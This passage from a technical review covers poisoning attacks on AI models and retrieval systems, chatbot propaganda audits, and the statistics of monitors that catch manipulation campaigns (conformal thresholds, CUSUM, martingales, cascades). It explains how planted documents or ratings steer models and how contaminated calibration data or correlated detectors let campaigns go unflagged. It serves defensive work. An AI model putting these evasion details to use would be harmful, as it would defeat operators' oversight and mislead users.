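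The attack was much weaker when the model answered open questions. Neither the animal nor the fake news affected its answers with up to 5,000 training examples, even when 40% were planted. In a preliminary test with 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure programming was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after the standard 200 examples. It may be easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to teach it a new fact. The models were small, and commercial services may have safeguards that Hillel and colleagues could not test.

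They did not test any detectors, but their explanation suggests what to measure. An operator could calculate the training gradient for each rating and look for groups of ratings whose gradients have unusually high pairwise cosine similarity. A simpler check would compare the number of approvals for a claim with the number of accounts that gave them. Hundreds of approvals from a few accounts, all for sentences about an animal that nobody else mentions, would be suspicious. The operator could also ask independent reviewers to rate the same answers, or train a copy of the model without the suspicious ratings and compare its answers with the original's.

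Recommender systems have a similar problem with fake ratings. *IndirectAD* (2025) lists detectors that group similar user profiles, examine the order of each user's actions, or follow links between users and the items they rated. Any of these could also flag honest users. For example, if an update makes a chatbot give the wrong date for an election, thousands of users may reject the same answer, and their ratings will all push the model in the same direction.

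### Answering from each document separately

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Normally the model reads all the documents together, so one planted document can determine the answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, tried to limit this influence with a system called RobustRAG:

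1. It retrieves several documents, ten by default.
2. The model answers the question from each document separately, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The system combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the one with the most votes.

Suppose someone asks for the world's highest mountain, and two planted documents out of the ten name Mount Fuji. If the other eight name Everest, Everest wins by eight votes to two. If six documents are planted, Fuji wins six to four, although every genuine document is correct.

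Real documents don't always agree or contain the answer. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the numbers of genuine documents that support the most popular answer and the runner-up. With $k'$ planted documents, the most popular answer is certain to win if

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'.$$

If four of the eight genuine documents name Everest, one names K2 and three have no answer, Everest leads by three. Two planted documents naming K2 can't overcome that lead. If only three genuine documents named Everest and one named K2, the two planted documents could force a tie.

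Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords, counts each at most once per answer, discards the rare ones, and asks the model to answer using the rest. With the settings for short answers, a keyword may be kept if it appears in only two of ten answers. Two planted documents could then be enough to keep "Fuji" in the list, and the model would have to choose between Fuji and Everest.

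With one planted document among ten, Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG guaranteed correct answers to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. The guaranteed accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten documents were planted. These guarantees hold whatever the planted documents contain, so they are stronger evidence than a test against known attacks. RobustRAG did better in such tests. On one set of short questions, prompt injection reduced ordinary RAG with the Mistral model to 5% accuracy, while RobustRAG reached 72%. RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long to answer as ordinary RAG.

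Later defences also need most of the retrieved documents to be genuine. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) justifies this assumption by arguing that planting a majority would take an attacker too many resources. *RAGSentinel* (2026) measures how each document changes a model's internal activations and removes the outliers. Two planted documents out of ten may stand out, but if six are planted and agree, the four genuine ones become the outliers and the filter could remove them. Once this kind of attack is large enough, it therefore causes agreement instead of disagreement.

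Researchers have also begun to test planted documents that support each other, as in *Cordon-MAS* (2026). Voting may also fail to protect the earlier step of choosing which documents to read. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) points out that the usual guarantees for majority voting apply to a single decision, while retrieval selects several documents.

A single planted text can be enough to manipulate a system's output when no other texts outweigh it. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) tested three systems that search the web and write reports. In one set of tests, when the systems encountered a planted text of about 21 words, they cited it 75% to 100% of the time and repeated its content 50% to 100% of the time. The simplest defence is to block websites where anyone can post, but that also removes honest reviews and advice.

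### Propaganda in chatbots' answers

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, is the best-known alleged attempt to influence chatbots by publishing many documents. It has about 150 sites, which mostly republish material from elsewhere, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

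Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked narratives from Manchester and Bern. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reports that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute these answers to "data voids", subjects with few reliable sources, rather than deliberate manipulation.

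The two audits used different prompts and chatbots, so 33% and 5% could both be correct. NewsGuard tested false claims that the network was known to have spread, which probably led chatbots to repeat its claims more often than everyday questions would. Alyukov and colleagues used thirteen prompts, which can cover only a few narratives, and they call their own analysis small-scale. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users receive propaganda.

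An article in Riddle argues that the findings are compatible, because propaganda does best on obscure subjects with little other coverage, known as data voids. This seems right, and a data void doesn't rule out manipulation, since a campaign may fill one on purpose. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be trying to do this. RobustRAG would also be weakest in data voids, because six of the ten documents it retrieves could come from the same network.

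### Whether the sources are independent

Independent sources often agree because what they say is true, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than agreement among planted sources, which have the same author. Counting how many sources agree can't distinguish the two cases.

Suppose a typical document has a 60% chance of making a certain claim if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. One document that makes the claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 3. Six independent documents multiply the odds by $3^6 = 729$, enough to turn odds of 1 to 10 into about 73 to 1. If five of the six are copies of the first, the copies add no evidence, and the odds rise only to 3 to 10. Correlated failure between models is the same problem, except that it comes from shared weaknesses rather than shared authorship.

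Common origin is the most direct evidence that sources are not independent. Danshyna reports in *Don't ask ChatGPT* that Viginum, a French government agency, traced the Pravda network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. An operator who knows this can count the whole network as one source. In the example with six planted documents, Everest would then win by four votes to one. Shared payment details or devices could likewise indicate that ratings or votes have a common origin.

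Copied wording can link documents whose owners are unknown. An analysis in Lawfare describes how specific terms from a false story recurred across the web as other sites spread it. If only 1 in 1,000 independent writers would use an odd phrase, finding it in two documents multiplies the odds of a common source by up to 1,000. Agreement on the main claim is much weaker evidence, because independent writers can state the same fact, such as that Everest is the highest mountain. Documents with different wording may still share a source, since a language model can easily rewrite an article.

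Timing is harder to interpret. Fifty articles about an obscure company published on the same morning may come from one author, but an earthquake would produce thousands of independent reports within hours. A burst is therefore stronger evidence of coordination when no public event explains it.

A shared source may also be honest. Hundreds of newspapers print the same news agency report, often word for word and on the same day, and the report is usually true. An operator can still count those copies as one source without deciding whether anyone is attacking the system.

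## Setting thresholds, adding up evidence and acting on an alarm

A detector that scores prompts, accounts or documents needs a threshold above which a score raises an alarm. Operators usually calibrate this threshold on past traffic. For example, to flag 1% of harmless cases, they set it at the 99th percentile of the scores of past cases.

### Thresholds from past traffic

A percentile is unreliable when there are few past scores. Conformal methods deal with this by ranking the new score $s$ among the $n$ past scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$. The conformal p-value is

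$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1},$$

and the operator raises an alarm if $p$ is at most the intended false-positive rate $\alpha$. Suppose the operator has 199 past weeks, and only one of them scored as high as the current week. Then $p$ is 2/200, or 1%, which is just low enough for an alarm at the 1% level. With 50 past weeks, the lowest possible value is 1/51, or about 2%, so a 1% alarm could never go off.

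This method keeps the false-positive rate at or below $\alpha$ for any distribution of scores, as long as past and present scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A harmless new week then has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top 1%.

Drift breaks this assumption, because once a service changes, a new score is no longer equally likely to land at each rank. When Khilar set thresholds using early weeks of ChatGPT conversations, alarms fired in 12% of later harmless weeks instead of the intended 1%. The later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any calibration week, and overall traffic had moved away from the old reference.

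Resampling whole weeks from the recent past worked better. The next table gives false-positive rates from an early experiment in which Khilar aimed for 5%. In the last row, the monitor also compared each past week with the traffic just before it, as it does with a new week.

| Source of the threshold | Groups of 100 accounts | Groups of 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Early weeks only | 18.8% | 56.2% |
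| Previous four weeks | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Previous four weeks, each compared with earlier traffic | 3.4% | 28.7% |

Using data from recent weeks solved the problem for small groups but not for larger ones. Khilar's final detectors, which used all earlier weeks, came closer to the intended number of false alarms, but Khilar advises operators to expect about twice that number.

It is also easy to overestimate how well a threshold has been tested. One of Khilar's detectors raised no false alarms in 960 samples of harmless traffic. If the samples were independent, the true false-alarm rate would almost certainly be below 0.3%. But they came from only 24 weeks, and samples from the same week resemble each other. If each week is counted as a single sample, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

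### Attacks already in the calibration data

Calibration also assumes that the past traffic was harmless. A campaign that was already running can raise the scores that the operator treats as normal, which makes the campaign harder to detect. Suppose three of the 199 past weeks contained the campaign and scored at least as high as the current week. The p-value is then at least 4/200, or 2%, and the alarm does not go off.

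In Khilar's tests, contamination cut the best detector's detection rate from 98% to 32%, and the same contamination cut the rates of two other detectors to 2% and 0%. A long history gives little protection against this, because a 1% threshold depends only on the highest 1% of past scores.

*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) studies the same problem in particle physics. It proves that if the contaminating cases tend to score higher than ordinary ones, they can only raise the p-values, which causes missed detections but no extra false alarms. This is a safe way to fail for physicists, who most want to avoid announcing a particle that doesn't exist, but for the operator of an AI service a missed attack may be the worse error.

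One remedy is to clean the calibration data. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) proposes an approximate method for removing outliers. Simply deleting the highest scores would be a mistake, since some belong to unusual but harmless cases. If the top 1% of past scores were all harmless and the operator deleted them, a 1% threshold set from the remaining scores would flag about 2% of harmless traffic.

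Another is to keep a set of reference data that later traffic can't alter. In one experiment, contamination had reduced a detector's detection rate from 95% to 12%, and a reference frozen from early weeks brought it back to 44%. The false-positive rate was then 5.2%, because frozen data go out of date. Khilar therefore recommends keeping frozen copies beside the rolling ones and watching how the thresholds drift. A threshold that keeps rising is worth investigating, but harmless drift can raise it too. A test that tracked the widening gap between the frozen and rolling references detected only 3% of the contaminating campaigns.

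People can also inspect the past weeks that most affect the threshold. In the 199-week example, the threshold is the second-highest past score, so carefully reviewing the few highest-scoring weeks would cover most of the risk.

### Adding up weak evidence

A campaign may stay below the threshold every week and still become detectable over several. Let $p_1(x_t)$ be the probability of what the monitor observes in week $t$ if a campaign is running, and $p_0(x_t)$ the probability if none is. The evidence from that week is the log-likelihood ratio

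$$\ell_t=\ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}.$$

If the weeks are independent, the operator can add up these numbers. The total is in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds of a campaign by about 2.7.

Suppose a weak detector fires in 40% of weeks with a campaign and 6% of weeks without one. Each week it fires adds $\ln(0.40/0.06)=1.90$ nats to the running total of evidence for a campaign, and each quiet week adds $\ln(0.60/0.94)=-0.45$. The total then rises by an average of 0.49 nats a week during a campaign and falls by an average of 0.31 otherwise.

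A simple running total would react slowly to a campaign that starts late. After 50 harmless weeks it would stand at about −15, and the campaign would need some 31 weeks just to bring it back to zero. The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum) avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$S_t=\max\!\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right).$$

The operator raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold, such as 4.6. If the detector fires in week 1, does not fire in week 2, and fires again in weeks 3 and 4, $S_t$ goes from 1.90 to 1.45, 3.35 and then 5.24, so the operator raises the alarm in week 4.

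The time this takes depends mainly on $D$, the average evidence per period while a campaign is running. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald showed that the best test that adds up evidence in this way needs, on average, about

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}$$

periods to detect a persistent campaign. With $\alpha$ at 1%, it must collect $\ln 100=4.6$ nats. If $D$ is 0.5 nats a week, that takes about nine weeks. A disguise that halves $D$ doubles the wait, and detection becomes impossible only when $D$ reaches zero, as it would for a campaign that exactly matched ordinary traffic.

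Wald's $\alpha$ is the probability of a false alarm in a test that starts once and eventually stops. CUSUM keeps restarting, so it will raise a false alarm sooner or later. A threshold of 4.6 guarantees an average of at least 100 weeks between false alarms.

The calculation also assumes that weeks are independent. If the same harmless class of students triggers the detector three weeks in a row, CUSUM adds 5.7 nats and raises an alarm, although the second and third weeks added little new information. And the operator has to guess $p_1$, since nobody knows in advance what the next campaign will look like.

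### Test martingales

If an operator applies a 1% test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with each week. In Khilar's later data, a quarter of campaign-free runs had at least one within 16 weeks. That is about the share expected if weeks were independent and the true weekly false-positive rate were 1.9%.

A test martingale limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator checks. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes it as the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the null hypothesis, here that past and present are exchangeable. Each week the capital changes according to the conformal p-value:

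$$M_t=M_{t-1}\,f(p_t),\qquad \int_0^1 f(p)\,dp=1.$$

The second formula makes the bet fair. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gambler's capital stays at 1 on average. The average is still 1 if the gambler stops on reaching 100, so the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. In general, an alarm set at $M_t\ge 1/\alpha$ has at most a probability $\alpha$ of ever going off by chance.

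One possible bet is $f(p)=1/(2\sqrt p)$. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Starting from 1, three weeks with p-values of 0.01 raise the capital to 125, which sets off the alarm. The operator doesn't have to specify what an attack looks like, although the capital grows faster with a bet that suits the attack.

This protection delays alarms. With 320 past samples, a single week could add at most about 2.24 nats in Khilar's version, so even an obvious campaign needed three weeks to reach 4.6. One detector caught a plain campaign in the first week with ordinary weekly tests and in the third with a martingale. By the third week, the small model trained on the stolen answers had gained 12.7 percentage points on school maths problems, compared with 8.8 by the first. For a disguised campaign, the same detector took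 15 weeks on the development data, and on the later data it typically gave no alarm within 16 weeks. Khilar did not measure how long the best detector would take with a martingale.

The capital also shrinks during harmless weeks. With the bet above, it would typically fall to about 0.00004 after a year of them, and a campaign with weekly p-values of 0.01 would then need ten weeks instead of three to trigger the alarm. The operator can restart the bet with fresh capital, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

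Statisticians mostly recommend these methods for detecting distribution shift. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents them as a way to monitor learning algorithms in use, and *WATCH* (2025) applies them to deployed AI models. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) suggests using them to detect when a calibrated detector no longer meets the assumptions behind its threshold. As with Detectron, the cause of an alarm may be harmless. If the operator immediately recalibrates on the new traffic, any manipulation campaign in it becomes part of the reference data.

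### Cascades

Operators can also combine evidence within a single case. In a cascade, a cheap first detector checks everything and passes only suspicious cases to a more accurate one. If the system raises an alarm only when both detectors flag a case, and their errors are independent, the rates multiply. Suppose the first has a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and the second has 95% and 5%. Together they have

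$$0.98\times0.95=93\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.02\times0.05=0.1\%.$$

If 1 case in 1,000 is hostile, about 5% of the first detector's alarms would be real, compared with 48% of the cascade's.

Each stage also misses some attacks, and later stages can't recover them. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) therefore set each stage of an image detector to catch 97% or 98% of attacks. Even so, five independent stages at 97% would catch only 86%. Each later stage was trained on harmless images that the earlier stages had failed to clear, so that the stages would not all fail on the same images.

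Independence is the weak point of the calculation. What matters is how often the second detector flags the harmless cases that the first has already flagged. With $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the two false-positive rates and $\phi$ for the correlation between the detectors' false alarms, the combined rate is

$$f_1f_2+\phi\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}.$$

In the example, a correlation of only 0.3 between the two detectors' false alarms raises the combined false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1.0%. On a service with 10 million harmless requests a day, that means 100,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. If the second detector flagged everything that the first did, the rate would stay at 2% and the second stage would be useless.

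Two disagreement scores computed from the same models' answers are likely to be strongly correlated. For example, a question that doesn't specify whether "Georgia" means the country or the US state splits the models, which raises both the vote entropy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Adding the two log-likelihood ratios would count the same evidence twice. A disagreement score and a payment record are less likely to be wrong at the same time, so a second signal of a different kind usually adds more information than a second disagreement score.

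Sending only some cases to the second stage can save a lot of compute. If the first stage uses $c_1$ units of compute per case, the second uses $c_2$, and a share $q$ of cases reaches the second stage, the average per case is $c_1+qc_2$. In an earlier system by Cunningham and colleagues, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second, which checked about 10% of traffic. The system therefore used about $1/3+0.1\approx0.43$ times as much compute as running the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of that total. A probe that needs almost no compute later replaced the first stage, avoiding most of the compute that stage had used.

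Some cascades, like the one Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini, pass an input to a second detector only when the first detector's score is inconclusive. The two detectors' error rates don't multiply in this design, because inputs that the first misclassifies with high confidence never reach the second.

A second stage does not always improve detection enough to justify the extra computation. *CT0* (2026) tested a fast classifier on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones. With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. Sending requests that scored between 0.3 and 0.7 to a slower language model raised these rates to 94.4% and 14.8%, but the slower model had to process about a third of the requests. Lowering the classifier's threshold to 0.2, with no second stage, caught 95.5% of the harmful requests and flagged 16.2%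 of the harmless ones, about three more harmless requests than with the second stage.

### Choosing a response

How sure an operator needs to be depends on the response. Suppose a response prevents harm $b$ if the case is an attack and causes harm $c$ if the user is innocent. With $P$ for the probability of an attack, responding does more good than harm if

$$P\,b>(1-P)\,c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

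If stopping an attack is worth 100 units and a mistaken refusal does 1 unit of harm to the user, the operator should refuse whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 1%. If a mistaken ban does 400 units of harm, the operator should ban only when that probability exceeds 80%. An alarm from the cascade above has a 48% chance of being real, so it would justify refusing the request but not banning the account.

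Responses also differ in how much they reveal to an attacker, who can use any visible reaction to learn what the detector flags.

| Response | Harm to an innocent user | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Staff may read private conversations | Nothing until staff act |
| Slowing or extra checks | Delay | Little, if response times vary anyway |
| Switching to a weaker model, with a notice | A worse answer | That the request was suspicious |
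| Refusing | No answer | Which request was suspicious |
| Banning | Loss of the service and stored work | That the account was suspicious, but perhaps not why |

Human review is the gentlest option but soon becomes expensive. Reviewing 10,000 false alarms a day at five minutes each would take about 100 people working eight hours a day. Reviewing accounts found by a group detector may be more manageable. Khilar estimates that one such detector would flag about 160 harmless accounts a week in a population of 100,000, which would take about 13 hours to review at the same speed.

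OpenAI uses several milder responses for requests about cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, and acknowledges that the system can mistake legitimate security work for misuse. For some versions of GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells users that a request needs extra safety checks and offers a faster but less capable model instead. Recent account activity can affect whether this happens.

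Hiding the response deprives an attacker of feedback, but it also misleads honest users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to secretly reduce the quality of answers about developing advanced language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, researchers objected that this would corrupt their tests of the model. The company relented the next day and switched to a visible downgrade to Claude Opus 4.8.

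Operators are more inclined to accept false alarms when an alarm triggers only a mild response. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had said fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions would trigger a downgrade. That upper limit is 100 times the 0.05% of traffic that the company's earlier classifier would have refused, although sessions and single requests aren't directly comparable. The question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, and the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that standard cancer terminology did too.

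Many false alarms fall on specialists. The first classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test but 26% of those from a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms at the same level of robustness, so some of these errors come from limited understanding of chemistry. Operators can also make exceptions for people whose work they have verified. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a pilot that gives approved users fuller access based on identity and trust.

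### Wrongful bans

A ban does the most damage when it also cuts off services that the user isn't suspected of misusing. In November 2026, a developer lost access to his Google account while trying to use Antigravity, Google's programming tool, and many others began to worry about their own email and photos. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google called the suspension a mistake and blamed its protection against account hijacking. Google also said that users who misuse Gemini or Antigravity lose access only to that service, and only after a warning.

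Human review doesn't always prevent such mistakes. In April 2026 Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American payments company. Its suspension notice, quoted in Financial Express' *Claude ‘takes down’ fintech startup as Anthropic suspends over 60 accounts*, said staff had checked the automated signals. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Anthropic apologised and that it restored access more than 15 hours after Belo's technology chief complained publicly. A reviewer who looks only at the signals that set off the alarm is likely to repeat the detector's error, so the review adds little, as in a cascade with related stages.

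Anthropic publishes figures on its bans and appeals. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,500 | 42,000 |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 10.6% |
| Overturned, as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.37% |

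In 2026 this meant about 2,200 appeals a day. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they are weak evidence about any particular detector.

They also don't show how many bans were wrong. Many innocent users may never appeal, so 0.37% is probably too low. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. That is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules, or who run thousands of fake accounts, have less reason to appeal. The rising share of successful appeals could mean that the detectors made more mistakes or that reviewers corrected more of them.

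An operator could get a much better estimate by reinvestigating a random sample of bans, whether or not the users appealed. If 20 of 1,000 turned out to be wrong, the true share would probably lie between 1% and 3%. The investigators would need evidence beyond the original signals, such as an explanation from the customer.
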